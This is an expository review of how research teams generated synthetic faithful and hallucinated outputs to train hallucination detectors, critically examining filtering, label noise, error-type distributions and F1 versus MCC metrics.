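Some of these are good training examples. "He was taken for his brother" leaves out "younger" but adds nothing, so it is faithful by SHROOM's rule. The job of carrying out the trash is clearly an unsupported addition.

Other labels are wrong or doubtful. "A word of advice" introduces advice the speaker is about to give, while "Give me some advice" asks for it, so the "faithful" label is wrong. "Something that is hot" is a doubtful definition of a word for heating the air, since a thing can be hot without heating the air much. The team found that the hallucination adapters often produced faithful text and the faithful adapters often produced hallucinated text.

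Some of this confusion may have come from the human labels. The adapters' training examples came from the validation set, which included the "cigarette" definition. If the adapter for wrong definitions trained on it, it learned to turn "A marijuana cigarette" into "A cigarette", an edit that two of the five annotators considered faithful. Annotators often disagreed like this, and the adapters had too few training examples for the clear cases to reliably outweigh the disputed ones.

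More than 9,000 of the 39,224 definitions the adapters generated began with "any" or "anything". If most of these came from one of the two definition adapters, a detector could have used the first word as a shortcut. Other outputs were hundreds of words long.

### Filtering by similarity

Rykov and colleagues cleaned the adapter data by removing outputs longer than 200 tokens (words or fragments of words), keeping only 500 of those beginning with "any" or "anything", and then filtering the remaining outputs by Mutual Implication Score (MIS).

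MIS measures whether two texts mean the same thing. A language model processes the pair in both orders, and a small classifier combines the two results into a score from 0 to 1. *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing*, a 2023 study on changing a text's level of formality, ranks MIS among the best measures of its kind and reports correlations with human judgement of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the dataset.

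For hallucinated outputs, the team kept scores from 0.1 to 0.5. An output above 0.5 is too close to the reference in meaning and may not be wrong, while one below 0.1 is probably too obviously wrong to help much in training a detector. For faithful outputs, they kept scores from 0.7 to 0.9, which removes both likely errors and near-copies. They chose these limits by trial and error.

| Task and label | Human-labelled examples | Outputs generated | Outputs kept |
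|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, faithful | 188 | 20,000 | 12,032 |
| Definitions, hallucinated | 175 | 19,224 | 5,939 |
| Translations, faithful | 211 | 17,056 | 3,572 |
| Translations, hallucinated | 179 | 18,093 | 7,758 |
| Paraphrases, faithful | 132 | 14,928 | 3,952 |
| Paraphrases, hallucinated | 132 | 13,961 | 2,839 |
| Total | 1,017 | 103,262 | 36,092 |

The filter discarded almost two thirds of the data. It also broke up many pairs, because it scored each output separately. Of the 7,758 hallucinated translations it kept, at least 4,186 have no faithful partner. Rykov and colleagues did not train their detector on matched pairs, but suggest doing so in future.

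MIS is an imperfect filter for this task because it measures agreement in both directions, while SHROOM requires only that the output follow from the reference. "A man bought a car" follows from "A man bought a red car", so it is faithful, but the reverse isn't true, and MIS may give the pair a middling score. If the hallucination adapter had written the shorter sentence by mistake, a score between 0.1 and 0.5 would have kept it in the data, wrongly labeled as a hallucination.

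### Results with the tuned detector

The team used the filtered data to fine-tune E5-Mistral, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They tried several mixtures of training data. The table gives each detector's accuracy on the validation set, with the untuned model for comparison.

| Training data for E5-Mistral | Model-agnostic | Model-aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.80 |
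| GPT-4 paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Adapter paraphrases | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Adapter translations | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Adapter definitions | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Adapter paraphrases and definitions | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| All adapter data | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| All adapter data and GPT-4 paraphrases | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Paraphrases and definitions together gave the best result, although definitions alone were nearly useless. Adding translations to this synthetic data lowered accuracy by six points in both tracks. The reason isn't obvious, since translations worked fairly well alone.

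Training on most of the mixtures made E5-Mistral worse. Only the best mixture beat the untuned model, and only in the model-agnostic track. The comparison is a little unfair to the tuned detectors, because the untuned model measures how similar two texts are, and the team chose the cut-off between "faithful" and "hallucinated" that gave it the highest accuracy on this same validation set.

On the test set, which gives a fairer comparison, the tuned detector scored 0.80 in the model-agnostic track, against 0.76 for the untuned model, and 0.77 in the model-aware track, against 0.78. Each track had 1,500 test outputs, so the tuned detector classified about 60 more correctly in the first track and about 15 fewer in the second.

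Even the four-point gain may not be entirely due to the synthetic data. The untuned model represents the two texts separately and compares the representations, while the tuned detector processes them together and passes the result to a trained classifier. Processing both texts together could account for some of the gain by itself.

SmurfCat's final entry combined the votes of several models, including the tuned E5-Mistral, and came 9th in the model-agnostic track and 17th in the model-aware track. The synthetic data may have contributed little to these rankings. When the team averaged models' scores instead of counting votes, a combination with the tuned detector reached 0.81 and 0.78 on the test set. Another, which used four models and no SmurfCat data, reached 0.81 and 0.79.

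### Why the data did not help MIS

Rykov and colleagues also tried to improve MIS, since it can serve as a detector as well as a filter. Adding their synthetic data to its training slightly lowered its validation accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.79 in the model-agnostic track and from 0.78 to 0.77 in the model-aware track.

The filter is a likely explanation. Every hallucinated adapter output that passed it had an MIS of at most 0.5, and every faithful one had at least 0.7, so MIS with a cut-off of 0.6 would already have matched the label on all 36,092 examples. The filter had removed the outputs where MIS did not match the label, including any that MIS had scored wrongly, so MIS could not learn from them.

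The same reasoning applies to E5-Mistral. Its training data contained only labels that MIS agreed with, so it may partly have learned to copy MIS. On the test set, the tuned E5-Mistral scored 0.80 and 0.77, the same scores that the paper's main results give for unmodified MIS. That could be a coincidence, but the synthetic data did not produce a detector better than MIS, the model used to filter it.

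PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, was more useful. Adding 108,463 of its human-labelled pairs raised MIS's validation accuracy to 0.82 in both tracks.

The paper gives conflicting test-set scores for unmodified MIS, so the effect of PAWS is unclear. The main results list 0.80 in the model-agnostic track and 0.77 in the model-aware track, but a separate comparison of MIS versions lists 0.77 and 0.80, probably because the columns were swapped. The version trained with PAWS scored 0.81 and 0.78. This is a gain of 0.01 in each track over the first pair of scores, but a gain of 0.04 and a loss of 0.02 relative to the second. The version with synthetic data scored 0.77 and 0.74, which doesn't improve on either pair.

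Building training data by hand did not guarantee a high ranking either. Mickus and colleagues report that another team, HalluSafe, built 3,000 training examples this way. The team came 25th in the model-agnostic track and 16th in the model-aware track, although its detector also differed from SmurfCat's in other ways.

### Did the adapters beat prompting?

The paper bases its case for adapters over prompting mainly on their scores in the model-agnostic track, 0.83 for the adapters and 0.76 for GPT-4. But the adapter data covered two tasks, while the GPT-4 data covered only paraphrasing. With paraphrase data alone, the adapters score 0.81, which reduces the gap from seven points to five. In the model-aware track, the gap is three points, 0.75 against 0.72. The adapters achieved this with about half as many examples, 6,791 against 13,718.

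Other differences could explain the remaining gap. The team filtered the adapter data but not the GPT-4 data. Many of the adapters' labels were also wrong before filtering, and nobody tested a detector on the unfiltered data. The same filter might have removed many of GPT-4's mislabelled omissions. The generators also started from different models, LLaMA2 and GPT-4, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the model.

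Style probably mattered as well. Rykov and colleagues found GPT-4's faithful paraphrases too formal and elaborate, and many of its hallucinated ones convoluted. SHROOM's outputs came from smaller, specialised systems and were often short and clumsy. The adapters each learned from more than a hundred such outputs, while the GPT-4 prompt contained only five examples of wrong paraphrases. Training a generator therefore has an advantage in imitating particular systems, but this doesn't show that adapters produce better errors in general. A prompt with more examples, or a request for short, plain sentences, might have narrowed the gap.

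The validation scores may also favour the adapters. The team trained them on examples from the validation set, and the total of 1,017 suggests that they used nearly all of its 1,000 outputs. The adapters could pass on the kinds of error and phrasing in these examples to the detector, though not the examples themselves. The GPT-4 prompt also used validation examples, but only a few.

There is no clear sign that this inflated the scores much. In the model-agnostic track, the tuned detector lost three points between validation and test, while the untuned one lost five. But the paper gives no test score for a detector trained on GPT-4 data, so the claim that adapters beat prompting is based only on validation scores.

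No experiment isolates the instruction's effect either. That would have required training the same adapters without the instruction and giving LLaMA2 the instruction without an adapter.

The team used about 1,000 human-labelled outputs to train generators, then trained a detector on what the generators produced. The paper also lacks a more basic comparison with a detector trained directly on the labelled outputs, so it is unclear whether using the generators improved the detector.

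For the 2025 competition that ATLANTIS also entered, the team again built a synthetic dataset and fine-tuned a language model on it, this time to mark hallucinated spans (Rykov, Olisov and colleagues, 2025, *SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3*). PsiloQA, a later dataset with the same first author, elicits hallucinations by withholding passages from the model instead of telling it to be wrong.

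## Rewriting a system's own answers in both directions

SmurfCat's adapters had to learn each system's writing style from one or two hundred examples. Editing a system's existing answers is a more direct way to match its style. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (2024), Zhang, Gangal and colleagues at the software company ASAPP had GPT-4 rewrite each system answer twice, once to make it faithful and once to make it hallucinated, and trained a small detector on the results. The detector did better than those trained on two earlier synthetic datasets, even though about half of the "faithful" rewrites contained hallucinations.

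### Why start from the system's own answers

The two earlier datasets, HaluEval and FADE, both use replies that people wrote for OpenDialKG, a collection of conversations about films, books, music and sport. The original replies serve as the faithful outputs. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong replies, while Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) made FADE's by rule, as they describe in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*. OpenDialKG links its conversations to a knowledge graph, a database of short facts such as who starred in which film. To create an error, Das and colleagues replaced a name in a reply with another name of the same type that had similar facts in the graph. In other versions they chose the least similar name, or one directly linked to the original.

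A detector trained on either dataset learns from human replies and altered human replies, but in use it judges a chatbot's replies. Zhang and colleagues argue that this mismatch weakens the detector. If the faithful and hallucinated versions both come from the chatbot's own answer, they should share its length, tone and habits of phrasing, which leaves the detector fewer superficial differences to rely on. When developers replace the chatbot, they can collect new answers and repeat the process for less than a cent per rewrite.

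Human replies are also less faithful than HaluEval and FADE assume. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) found that more than 60% of the responses in standard dialogue benchmarks were hallucinated. They didn't study OpenDialKG, but people chatting about films in that dataset presumably also add opinions and things they remember.

It is less clear that the answers must come from the exact model the detector will check. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that detectors usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on text from models other than the one they were trained on. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), leaving a model out of training lowered the average score from 0.840 to 0.808. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large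 Language Models* (2026), a detector trained only on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers still worked well on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Qwen model.

The losses are much larger when a detector trained on one model's internal activations is applied to another's. *CHORD* (2026) found that the performance of such detectors fell almost to chance. Zhang and colleagues' detector reads only text, so the smaller losses are more relevant to it. But all these experiments test transfer between models, so they provide little evidence about transfer from human writing to model output.

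### One reply, rewritten twice

In one conversation, the chatbot has three facts to work from: Robert Downey Jr. stars in *Iron Man*, he also starred in the crime film *Zodiac*, and *Zodiac* stars Jake Gyllenhaal. The user remarks that Downey was in *Zodiac* too.

- **Chatbot's answer:** "Yes, he starred alongside Jake Gyllenhaal in that one. Quite a gripping film!"
- **Faithful rewrite:** "Yes, he starred in Zodiac, which is a crime fiction film."
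- **Hallucinated rewrite:** "Yes, he starred alongside Chris Hemsworth in that one. Quite a gripping film!"

For the hallucinated version, GPT-4 is prompted to remove, replace or add a short piece of information. The error should be hard to spot even for someone with all the facts, and the length should stay about the same. The prompt contains no list of error types and no worked examples, so GPT-4 chooses the error. If the answer already contains a hallucination, GPT-4 should produce one that is harder to detect.

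For the faithful version, the prompt states that the answer contains a hallucination and asks GPT-4 to correct it lightly, keeping the style. GPT-4 may remove or replace information but not add any. Every word of the result, including any common knowledge, must be verifiable from the facts and the conversation.

The chatbot's answer about *Zodiac* was already nearly faithful, since only the word "gripping" lacks support. GPT-4 removed that remark, but also the mention of Gyllenhaal, who appears in the facts. The faithful rewrite is correct and mostly repeats what the user just said. The hallucinated rewrite changes one name and keeps the chatty ending. If GPT-4 often removed lively remarks only from the faithful rewrites, a detector could learn to associate such remarks with hallucination. Zhang and colleagues asked for matching styles but don't report whether the two sets of rewrites match.

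### Results on two sets of dialogues

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 play the chatbot, using facts and conversations from OpenDialKG. GPT-4 wrote both the original answers and the rewrites, which makes their styles easier to match than if another chatbot had written the originals. Crowdworkers rated 402 answers on a scale from −2 (strong hallucination) to +2 (completely faithful), with no zero. The researchers used the 312 answers that scored above 1 or below −1 as the test set and the other 90 to choose training settings. They used another 2,000 answers as source material for the rewrites.

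The detector was T5-base, which has 223 million parameters. The researchers trained copies of it on the rewrites, HaluEval and FADE, and compared them with methods that need no training on hallucination data. SelfCheckGPT checks an answer against other answers the system gives to the same prompt. G-Eval prompts GPT-4 with a rating guide. SCALE uses a natural language inference model to look for support in each part of the source. The table gives each method's macro F1 and speed.

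| Detector | Macro F1 | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, question-answering version | 0.536 | 60.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | 0.579 | 0.93 |
| G-Eval | 0.608 | 2.79 |
| SCALE | 0.687 | 0.22 |
| T5 trained on FADE | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| T5 trained on HaluEval | 0.702 | 0.20 |
| T5 trained on the rewrites | 0.762 | 0.20 |

The lead over HaluEval is six points, or roughly 19 of the 312 answers, so luck may account for some of it. The lead over G-Eval is much larger, so a small model trained on GPT-4's rewrites was better at finding hallucinations than GPT-4 with a rating guide. All the scores would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the test set leaves out answers with less clear ratings.

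The detector's F1 was 0.812 for faithful answers and 0.713 for hallucinated ones. These scores imply that it caught about 88 of the 132 hallucinated answers in the test set and wrongly flagged about 27 of the 180 faithful ones.

The second test used BEGIN, a benchmark that Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. Human annotators sorted its roughly 12,000 replies from four older dialogue systems into three classes: fully supported by the source, not fully supported, and generic, such as "I don't know about that". GPT-4 therefore also rewrote each reply to be vague. Three rewrites per class for each of 1,228 replies gave about 11,000 training examples.

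T5 scored 0.473 after training on these rewrites. The next-highest score, 0.459, came from a T5 model trained on BEGIN-Adversarial, the benchmark's own synthetic training data. A prompted GPT-4 scored 0.323. None of these scores is good, given that always answering "not fully supported" would score about 0.27.

Rewriting may have helped less here because the competing training data was closer to the benchmark. Many of BEGIN-Adversarial's unsupported replies came from GPT-2, which the researchers had given altered facts, and a GPT-2 system also wrote some of the benchmark's replies. But GPT-4's edits may have removed some of the older systems' clumsiness.

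Zhang and colleagues also used BEGIN to test the detector trained on OpenDialKG rewrites, after merging BEGIN's generic and unsupported classes. It scored 0.518, compared with 0.543 for a prompted GPT-4 and 0.455 for guessing. The detector lost most of its advantage, although BEGIN's sources are also much longer and consist of ordinary text instead of short facts.

### Whether the errors resemble real ones

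The prompt let GPT-4 choose which errors to introduce, so they could have been of any kind. Zhang and colleagues sorted 144 of the hallucinated rewrites by hand and compared their errors with the chatbot's real errors and with those in HaluEval and FADE.

| Type of error | Real errors | Rewrites | HaluEval | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an attribute to something, or changes one | 54.0% | 53.0% | 43.5% | 15.6% |
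| Adds or changes a relation between things | 7.0% | 22.0% | 15.0% | 9.9% |
| Brings in a new person or thing | 5.0% | 16.0% | 37.0% | 67.5% |
| Claims knowledge or abilities the chatbot lacks | 2.7% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Other faulty inference | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| None of these | 31.0% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| KL divergence from real errors | – | 0.340 | 0.671 | 1.527 |

KL divergence measures how far one set of proportions is from another, and is zero if they are identical. It is the sum, over error types, of each type's share in the first set times the logarithm of that share divided by the type's share in the second set. FADE's score is high almost entirely because of new names, which make up 67.5% of its errors but 5% of the real ones. They alone contribute 0.675 × ln(0.675/0.05), or about 1.76, and other types bring the total down slightly.

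FADE matched poorly even though Das and colleagues had tried to copy real errors. They had people classify the mistakes of a GPT-2 chatbot, found that it most often brought in something similar to the right name or detail, and built one version of their dataset with the error types in the same proportions. GPT-4 seldom brings in similar names or details on the same conversations, though the two teams used different categories, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Evidently, a list of errors drawn up for one model can fit a later one badly, and rewriting a system's own answers doesn't require such a list.

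Almost a third of the chatbot's real errors fit none of the five named types, compared with 5% of the rewrites. The KL score hardly reflects this gap, because Zhang and colleagues weighted each type by its share in the synthetic data. That penalises synthetic errors the chatbot rarely makes more than real errors the synthetic data lacks. Weighting by the real shares gives about 0.44 for the rewrites, 0.90 for HaluEval and 1.16 for FADE. The order stays the same, but the rewrites look less close to the chatbot's real errors than they did under the original weighting.

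### How many of the labels are wrong

Zhang and colleagues had people check 100 of the chatbot's answers and GPT-4's rewrites of them. The checkers judged 41% of the original answers faithful, compared with 51% of the rewrites meant to be faithful and 5% of those meant to be hallucinated. GPT-4 was therefore very good at introducing errors but poor at removing them.

GPT-4 corrected only 11 of the 59 answers that contained a hallucination, and it added a hallucination to one of the 41 that were already faithful. This left 49 of the "faithful" rewrites with the wrong label. The low correction rate isn't very surprising, because the prompt for the original answers had already asked GPT-4 to be faithful. When it tried again with the same facts, it may have overlooked the same things.

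The checkers may also have been strict. They judged 41% of the 402 answers faithful, while the crowdworkers who rated the same answers judged 54% faithful. The crowdworkers' instructions allowed small talk that the facts don't support, and more of the "faithful" rewrites might have passed by that standard.

Taking the check at face value, a balanced training set of 1,000 rewrites would look like this:

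| Label | Actually faithful | Actually hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faithful" | 255 | 245 | 500 |
| "Hallucinated" | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 labels, 270 are wrong, so the label noise is 27%. The errors are 245 hallucinated outputs labelled "faithful" and 25 faithful outputs labelled "hallucinated". Chen and colleagues found that label noise of 15% lowered a detector's F1 by about three points, and the noise here is nearly twice that level.

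### How a detector can learn from such labels

The table shows why the detector could still improve. Of the 720 outputs that are actually hallucinated, 475 (66%) are labeled "hallucinated". Of the 280 that are actually faithful, 255 (91%) are labeled "faithful". The more common label is correct for both kinds of output, so a detector that learned to give each kind its more common label would make no mistakes, even though 27% of its training labels were wrong.

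In practice a detector falls short of this, but the noisy labels can still show which of two detectors is better. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share u of faithful outputs and misses a share v of hallucinated ones. Its true balanced error is the average of the two, (u + v)/2. Measured against the noisy labels, its errors are:

- "faithful" rewrites that it flags: 0.51u + 0.49(1 − v)
- "hallucinated" rewrites that it passes: 0.95v + 0.05(1 − u)

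The average of these is the apparent error, and it simplifies to

apparent error = 0.46 × true error + 0.27.

A perfect detector appears to be wrong 27% of the time and a guessing one 50% of the time. Other detectors fall in between, in order of their true error, so training that lowers the apparent error also lowers the true error. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved the general rule in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. The number 0.46 is the difference between the shares of faithful outputs in the two sets, 51% and 5%. A smaller difference weakens the training signal, so a detector needs more examples.

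This may also explain the results of the paper's ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time. Zhang and colleagues first replaced the faithful rewrites and then the hallucinated ones with the chatbot's original answers, 41% of which were faithful according to the check.

| Outputs labelled "faithful" | Outputs labelled "hallucinated" | Actually faithful in each | Difference | Label noise | Macro F1 |
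|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrites | Hallucinated rewrites | 51% and 5% | 46 points | 27% | 0.762 |
| Original answers | Hallucinated rewrites | 41% and 5% | 36 points | 32% | 0.683 |
| Faithful rewrites | Original answers | 51% and 41% | 10 points | 45% | 0.509 |

The detector's F1 falls as the faithful and hallucinated sets become more alike. Without the hallucinated rewrites, the sets are so similar that the detector does barely better than guessing, which would score about 0.50. The faithful rewrites raise F1 by eight points, even though GPT-4 corrected few answers.

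They also account for the lead over HaluEval. Without them, the detector scored 0.683, slightly below the 0.702 of the detector trained on HaluEval, which uses human replies as its faithful examples. So using the chatbot's own answers was not enough to beat HaluEval. The datasets also differ in which model wrote the errors, ChatGPT for HaluEval and the stronger GPT-4 here, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the chatbot's answers. Having GPT-4 rewrite the human replies with the same prompts would have isolated it, but the paper doesn't include that test.

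The rule about noisy labels assumes that the hallucinations in the "faithful" set are of the same kind as those in the "hallucinated" set. That probably isn't true here, because nearly all the hallucinations in the "faithful" set are the chatbot's own uncorrected mistakes, while the "hallucinated" set also contains GPT-4's deliberate ones. A detector could learn to flag the deliberate mistakes and accept the natural ones, which are the ones it will encounter in use. The test results are consistent with some of this, since the detector missed a third of the real hallucinations but wrongly flagged only 15% of the faithful answers.

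Developers could correct for the noise during training. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* that two unlabelled sets are enough to estimate any classifier's error if one class is more common in the first set than in the second, and if that class's share is known both in each set and where the classifier will be used. A check of 100 answers, like Zhang and colleagues', gives a rough estimate of the shares in the two sets. But this correction makes the same assumption about the two sets, so it wouldn't stop a detector from accepting natural errors.

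Removing the bad examples would address the problem more directly. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) also prompts a model for both truthful and hallucinated answers, and adds a filter in which a model picks the better of two answers. For Zhang and colleagues' data, the filter would have to find the 48 errors in every 100 rewrites that GPT-4 had left in place, so GPT-4 might not be the best model to use as the filter.

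## Controlling error types and removing differences of style

GPT-4 chose the errors itself when it rewrote a chatbot's answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether the faithful and hallucinated versions matched in style. Xie and colleagues at Amazon tried to control both the errors and the style. Their method is for developers who have examples of good replies but no record of their application's mistakes, because it isn't in use yet. The developers describe the mistakes they expect, and a language model writes replies containing those mistakes in the style of the good ones. Detectors trained this way scored well on similar synthetic data. Most of the benefit came from specifying the errors, and little from matching the style.

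### How a length shortcut fails in use

HaluEval's hallucinated answers were longer than its faithful ones, so detectors could learn to judge answers by length, which fails in use. Suppose the training data answers the question of when the Eiffel Tower opened with the faithful "1889" and the hallucinated "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1892, after three years of delays." A detector that learned from such pairs to flag every answer of more than five words would pass the wrong answer "1892" and flag the correct answer "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889."

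Almost the same trick works on PHANTOM, whose shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words. Chen and colleagues report a median length of 25 words for faithful answers, so flagging every answer of 28 words or more would be at least 75% accurate. Other surface features are less useful. For example, 71.1% of hallucinated answers contain a number, but so do 66.9% of faithful ones.

How well an answer's length predicts hallucination depends on the application. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 on ordinary questions. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length had an AUROC of 0.782 overall, but it did no better than guessing (0.449) on narrow questions with short answers. A detector that relies on length will therefore work in some applications and fail in others, and its score on the training benchmark won't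 show which ones.

Developers can check for this by scoring a detector separately on short and long outputs. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided its test outputs into four equal groups by length, and its detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing every detector with a naive classifier that uses only such surface features, and testing the detector on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it.

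### From three error patterns to 4,000 samples

Xie and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts while generating the data. Their procedure has five steps.

1. **Collect faithful replies.** They sampled 1,000 from each of three dialogue datasets: OpenDialKG; ReDial, in which people recommend films; and SalesBot, a set of automatically generated conversations that move from small talk to a task such as making a booking.
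2. **Describe the errors.** A person writes a short description of each error pattern and one demonstration, which consists of a conversation, a good reply and a bad reply.
3. **Summarise the style.** Claude 3 Sonnet reads the good replies in batches and lists the features of each batch. It then merges the lists, again in batches, until only a few features remain.
4. **Generate candidates.** The generator receives an error pattern, the style features, a conversation and its good reply. It writes three hallucinated candidates.
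5. **Score them.** The same model acts as a judge and gives each candidate a score from 1 to 10, with higher scores for replies that are more hallucinated and more plausible. The candidate with the highest score goes into the dataset.

Each faithful reply gets three hallucinated counterparts, one per pattern, so a dataset has 1,000 faithful and 3,000 hallucinated samples. Xie and colleagues repeated this with six generators, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Claude 3, Llama 2 and Mixtral families. Safety-trained generators may refuse to write false replies.

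All three demonstrations use the same conversation, in which a user asks what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". In the good reply, the assistant names Chris Brown as the singer, gives the year as 2010, and admits that it doesn't know what "3x" means.

| Pattern | What the generator has to do | Bad reply in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Entity inconsistency | Replace the right name with a dissimilar one | Names LeBron James as the singer; otherwise unchanged |
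| Irrelevant content | Ignore the context of the conversation | "3x means three times or thrice in mathematics" |
| Nonsensical response | Disrupt the flow of the conversation | "Chris Brown sings it and it was released in 2010" |

Only the LeBron James reply is clearly a hallucination. The "nonsensical" reply is the good reply without its last clause, so it contains no new claim. The "irrelevant" reply is arguably the only attempt to answer the question. Xie and colleagues intended the patterns to cover any unwanted behaviour, which is reasonable for a developer, but up to two thirds of their "hallucinated" samples may therefore be merely unhelpful or off topic.

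Some of the style features describe content. Besides short, informal replies, the OpenDialKG list includes accurate facts and relevance to the conversation, which the error patterns are supposed to undermine. The prompt gives the error patterns priority where they conflict with the style features.

The judge improves on HaluEval's selection step, which was set up to choose the correct answer and so favoured candidates that were right by accident. This judge should score correct answers lower because they aren't hallucinated. But Xie and colleagues give it only the conversation and the candidates, not the good reply. If a candidate for the "Yeah 3x" conversation correctly named Chris Brown, the judge could mark it down only by using information about the song that wasn't in its input. The method also sets no minimum score, so one of the three candidates enters the dataset even if none contains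 an error. Xie and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

Judging could also bring back the difference in length. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers and answers with specific details such as figures and citations. If the judge often picks the longest of three candidates, the hallucinated samples will be longer on average than the generator's own output, whatever the style features specify.

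### What an F1 of 0.938 means here

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 70% of each dataset and tested it on 20%. Its F1 averaged 0.938 over the three dialogue datasets and six generators. When they prompted each generator to classify the data it had written, the average F1 was 0.613.

The paper doesn't state which class the F1 refers to, but the detailed results suggest the hallucinated one. On OpenDialKG, the prompted Llama 2 13B scored 0.401 overall and at most 0.370 on any single error pattern. The overall score pools the patterns, which triples the number of hallucinated samples but leaves the number of faithful ones, and therefore of false alarms, unchanged. This raises F1 for the hallucinated class but would have lowered it for the faithful class.

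If the test sets keep the ratio of three hallucinated samples to one faithful sample, a detector that flags every sample as hallucinated has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.857. The trained detectors score only about eight points higher than this, a far smaller lead than they have over the prompted models. *HalluScan* (2026) includes a flag-everything detector among its baselines.

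The prompted models' low average doesn't mean that they were useless. Consider a test set with 600 hallucinated and 200 faithful replies:

- Detector A flags all 800. Its F1 is 0.857.
- Detector B flags 450 of the hallucinated replies and 10 of the faithful ones. Its F1 is 0.849.

Detector B is far more useful, but A has the higher F1. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem by measuring the correlation between a detector's verdicts and the labels. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses or, by convention, always gives the same answer. Detector A scores 0 and detector B about 0.61.

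Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) report MCC for this reason in *HalluPeer*. They had a model insert errors into human-written peer reviews of research papers and tested whether detectors could tell which reviews contained an error. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.68, barely above the score of about 0.67 from flagging every review, and its MCC was only 0.21. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.84 and an MCC of 0.69, so a small detector trained on synthetic errors can beat a much larger prompted one on errors of the same kind.

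Scores also varied widely among the prompted models in Xie and colleagues' experiment, which averaged 0.613. Llama 2 13B and the smaller Mixtral model scored below 0.45 on every dataset, while Mixtral Large scored about 0.835 on all three.

### Errors from unseen generators

Xie and colleagues tested each detector on data from the generator that wrote its training data, and then on data from the other generators. The average F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.846, slightly below the 0.857 for flagging everything. When they trained detectors on the same total amount of data but mixed from two or three generators, the average on unseen generators rose to 0.878. The table breaks down these averages into figures that are each averaged over the three dialogue datasets.

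| Training data from | F1 on data from the same generators | F1 on data from unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.985 | 0.708 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.940 | 0.854 |
| Both Llama 2 models | 0.958 | 0.819 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.938 | 0.844 |
| Mixtral Large | 0.924 | 0.904 |
| Both Mixtral models | 0.912 | 0.927 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.958 | 0.844 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.884 | 0.921 |
| Both Claude 3 models | 0.896 | 0.870 |
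| The three smaller models | 0.951 | 0.841 |
| The three larger models | 0.901 | 0.937 |

The choice of generator seems to matter more than mixing generators. A detector trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's data alone transferred better than one trained on a mixture of Sonnet's and Haiku's, and the larger Llama 2 model's data also worked better alone than mixed. Mixing helped in the Mixtral family. The best result came from combining the three larger models' data, but that detector was tested on unseen data from the three smaller models, whose errors may be easier to detect.

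The detector trained on Llama 2 13B's outputs scored highest on data from its own generator but transferred worst to data from other models. Llama 2 13B's hallucinated replies probably shared some obvious feature that the other models' replies lacked. Sonnet's errors were the hardest to detect, and a detector trained on them did better on other models' errors than on Sonnet's own. A very high score on data from the same generator may therefore be a sign that the detector will transfer poorly.

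Lin and colleagues found much better transfer. They trained their detectors on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B, and F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average when Mistral or Llama models inserted the errors instead. One reason may be that their method changes individual sentences in a human-written review, so less of the text can show the generator's style. They also control the errors more finely. Their list of error types has 265 entries, starting with nine broad categories such as wrong numbers and exaggeration. A model checks that each error suits the sentence, so a wrong number goes into a sentence that contains numbers, and another check discards edits that don't change the meaning. Their detectors were also much larger than RoBERTa, which may explain some of the better transfer.

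### Errors of an unseen type

To see whether detectors could catch kinds of error that were not in their training data, Xie and colleagues trained them on two of the three patterns and tested them on the third. The table gives the average F1 on each pattern, with and without that pattern in the training data.

| Dataset | Wrong entity | Nonsensical | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG, pattern included | 0.858 | 0.932 | 0.947 |
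| OpenDialKG, pattern left out | 0.451 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| ReDial, pattern included | 0.849 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| ReDial, pattern left out | 0.719 | 0.965 | 0.951 |
| SalesBot, pattern included | 0.932 | 0.978 | 0.987 |
| SalesBot, pattern left out | 0.751 | 0.975 | 0.977 |

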